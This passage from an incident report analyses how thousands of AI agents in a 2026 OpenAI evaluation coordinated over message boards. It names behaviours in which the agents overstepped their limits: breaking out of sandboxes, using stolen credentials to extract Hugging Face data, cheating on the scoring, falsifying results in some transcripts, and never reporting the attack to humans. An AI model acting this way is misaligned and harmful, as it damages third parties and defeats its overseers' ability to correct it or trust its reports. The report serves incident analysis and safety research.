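| Agents on the board for at least four hours before the attack | 533 | Over 90% |

OpenAI did not let the investigators publish the exact number of agents it launched. The 3.5% figure assumes 20,000 agents, the smallest number that "tens of thousands" could mean.

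The same method as before would give a pairwise correlation, r, of about 0.9 for the agents in the third row, compared with about 0.2 for Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. But these agents had been reading each other's messages for hours, so the 0.9 reflects those messages as well as the similarity of the copies. It also comes from a single incident, so it can't be used to estimate how often such a cause would arise.

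About 500 agents used the board but did not join. Most of them probably never had to decide whether to join, because at most 53 of the 533 agents that were there beforehand did not join. Many of the other runs had presumably ended before July 11.

About 95% of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. In the investigators' main set of records, 1,074 agents that had used the board ran on the research model and 122 on Sol. These figures imply that roughly 60% of the research model's agents on the board joined the attack, compared with about 30% of Sol's. Sol's agents may have been less inclined to join, or they may have been running at different times. Either way, using a second model did not keep its agents out of the attack.

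### Agents that refused or objected

Wijk and colleagues found few refusals. One agent recognised the activity on the board as malicious and decided not to take part. Another obtained access that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. It held back because of the ethical risk, but kept using its stolen login details.

A third agent asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another agent vetoed the plan because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the third agent dropped it. The agent that vetoed it appears to be the one that had found the login details and first extracted private data from Hugging Face's servers.

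Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators concluded that ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did.

No agent told a human what was happening. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some decided that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to report and didn't look for one. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead, and one of them called for urgent containment after finding a private key in a log.

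None of the 1,300 agents involved reported the attack. Rohin Shah's list of possible warnings included one AI exposing another, and a company might hope that at least one of so many agents would raise the alarm. If the agents had been independent, the rule of three would put the chance of a given agent reporting the attack below about 0.2%. They were not independent, so they may all have stayed silent for the same reason, such as having no obvious person to tell. A reporting channel might have changed that, and it would be easy to test.

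### Training, unsolvable tasks and messages

OpenAI's explanation starts with training. The company reviewed old records and found that agents had sometimes earned rewards by breaking out of their assigned tasks. One agent, which had to rebuild a software library without seeing the original, found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. In one of the training runs behind the research model, agents tried to probe the surrounding systems more often over time. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as frequent overall, but serious ones, such as those sharing forbidden data, rose sharply.

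This is good evidence that training rewarded similar behaviour. OpenAI infers that the habit carried over to July, but says only that training "likely" made the idea of using the store as a message board more evident. The investigators could not check this because how the behaviour arose in training was outside their remit, and they could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away.

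The fresh start on July 6 erased all the earlier messages, but agents had another board within a day of starting work, so old messages can't explain why the behaviour came back. The most likely causes are the models' weights, the tasks and a store that all the agents could still reach, because these survived the repair. OpenAI also notes that the research model had gone through training while the earlier message board and internet access existed.

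The evidence that the tasks played a role is stronger. Of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests, 198 have never been solved by any model. These were 22% of all tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to use the board. These are correlations, since neither account describes a repeat of the test without the unsolved tasks. A plausible explanation is that an agent that can't succeed honestly keeps looking for other ways.

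Another common cause was the agents' mistaken belief about a second check, which they had inferred from the same paper. If they had submitted the flags they already had, many would have passed the test by cheating and might never have attacked Hugging Face.

One agent found the login details, and messages made them available to hundreds of agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with a single coordinating agent. The jump from about 20% to more than 90% came soon after one agent posted proof that the attack worked, as would be expected in a cascade.

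But agents also had the same ideas independently. Two message boards started within hours of each other on July 8, two agents separately broke out of their sandboxes on July 9, and two agents probably invented private mailboxes independently a few hours apart. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scoring system, and only 25 were acting on an assignment from another agent. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the agents, and the investigators did not check its classifications in detail.

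The evidence suggests that the shared weights and tasks gave the agents a common motive, and that the messages turned many separate attempts to cheat into one attack. Without the messages, the agents would probably still have cheated widely, but the break-in would have been much smaller. Neither account proves this, because the weights, tasks and messages all influenced the agents at once.

### How well the agents cooperated

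Shah had also doubted that identical systems would cooperate easily if each had a goal that concerned only itself. In ExploitGym, each agent's score depended on its own task, yet agents gave away discoveries that did nothing for their own scores. Some, including one that wrote "Sacrifice rational," deliberately risked wrecking their runs to test an idea for the group.

That was often true in a narrow sense, because many volunteers had already seen their flag and thought the imaginary check would fail them anyway. Others had almost used up their budgets. Still, Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents that only took from the others, although an agent could in principle have gained by it.

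The agents also cooperated clumsily. They overwrote each other's work and accidentally impersonated each other. One announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another announced that a wave of restarts was coming and persuaded agents to hurry, but no wave came at the predicted time. The attack still succeeded, partly because hundreds of agents were trying and only a few had to find something that worked.

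### How long correction took

The length of the correction window depends on which event counts as the first bad action:

| Starting point | Date (2026) | Time until OpenAI began stopping the tests |
|---|---|---|
| First message between agents | May 12 | 68 days |
| A team sees an agent using the board | Around May 26 | About 54 days |
| Responders trace an alert to the test | June 27 | 22 days |
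| Agents set up a new board | July 8 | 11 days |
| Agents extract private data from Hugging Face | July 11 | 8½ days |
| The alert that led to the shutdown | July 19 | 5½ hours |

Hugging Face ended the attack on its own systems much sooner, two to three days after the agents first extracted its data. OpenAI took far longer to notice the problem and recognise it as serious than to stop the tests. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, so k reached the tens of thousands even without counting the commands they ran.

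All the corrections were containment measures. Hugging Face cut off access, and OpenAI blocked the test, locked the models away and paused training. OpenAI plans to discourage this kind of behaviour when it trains later models, but it did not retrain the agents to stop the attack. More training of the same kind might have made the problem worse, because earlier training had sometimes given similar decisions good scores.

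OpenAI says the monitoring it now runs on its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This may be right, but responders received the June 27 alert and let the test continue. Under the new rules, staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, which addresses that mistake more directly than a better alarm would.

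### Which actions would have looked minor

Many of the steps that led to the attack would have seemed odd but harmless to a reviewer who saw only one of them. One agent left a note asking for a missing file. Another posted login details that were already public. A third made a routine request for access to a private dataset. Others repeated a fellow agent's experiment to see if it worked.

Running commands on another company's servers is serious even if one agent does it once. As in the earlier bank example, small steps led to a situation where a single action could do real damage.

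OpenAI considered the test safe mainly because it ran in a sandbox. If the sandbox had held, almost nothing the agents did could have hurt anyone outside it. Once agents could get out, the test became much more dangerous, even though the model, the tasks and the instructions had not changed.

### How reliable the accounts are

The incident happened in a test with safeguards switched off, unusually large budgets and many tasks that may be impossible, so it provides little direct evidence of how often customers' agents would behave this way.

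The investigators' access was also limited. They spent six days on site over three visits. On the first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts, which contained around 30% of the relevant activity. The final set of about 1,300 contained more than 90% of it. To check this, they chose 100 messages at random and traced 99 to an agent in the set. Their investigation covered June 26 to July 13, so the accounts of the message boards in May and the break-in to OpenAI's systems on July 19 rely on OpenAI's own statements.

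OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to 30. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They also admit that their worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting choices, though they stand by their conclusions.

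The agents tampered with some of the evidence, falsifying results in at least 96 transcripts (about 7%). All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but more skilful falsification would be harder to find.

The investigation's most unusual weakness is that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, did much of the analysis, because there was far too much material for three people to read. Sol's agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, Sol didn't make clear that an agent had deliberately given malicious code an innocent-sounding description. The investigators didn't catch Sol lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

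This affects some findings much more than others. The counts of 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages come mainly from text searches, which are hard to get badly wrong. The count of 700 attackers, the description of the agents' motives and the finding that a handful considered telling a human all depend on Sol's reading of the transcripts.

### Disagreement over how serious it was

OpenAI describes the behaviour as "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario" and attributes it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. It stresses that the attack did not affect its customers' data. But in the same document, it calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, and warns other organisations to expect similar attacks from criminals.

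The incident was unusual in scale, and its full combination of behaviors may be rare, but the individual behaviors were not. OpenAI's own timeline makes the incident harder to call an outlier. Agents used improvised message boards in May, in June and again after the July repair, and some of the May activity came from training runs unconnected to ExploitGym. OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models involved had a general tendency to create such boards. AISI's agents, running on another company's model, also left messages for each other that same month.

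The two accounts also differ on motive. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions, while the investigators think that most agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Sol classified this as the main motive for about 60% of the 100 agents it examined, and getting solutions or other agents' records as the main motive for about 30%, though the categories overlap. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test, not to harm Hugging Face.

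Both accounts report little sign that agents tried to hide from people. Most of the deception targeted automated checks, although a few agents gave malicious files misleading descriptions. This looks unlike the patient, hidden failure that some alignment researchers fear. The investigations did not cover whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

The strongest reassurance comes from a follow-up experiment in which OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the software and instructions that its customers' coding agents use. In some cases, the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. These results are preliminary and come from OpenAI alone, but Wijk and colleagues also thought the filters OpenAI had switched off would probably have blocked many of the attack's steps.

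A hundredfold reduction would turn 700 attackers into about seven. Seven could still be enough for a break-in, since in July one agent found the login details and was also the first to extract the data, but there would have been far fewer agents to take it further.
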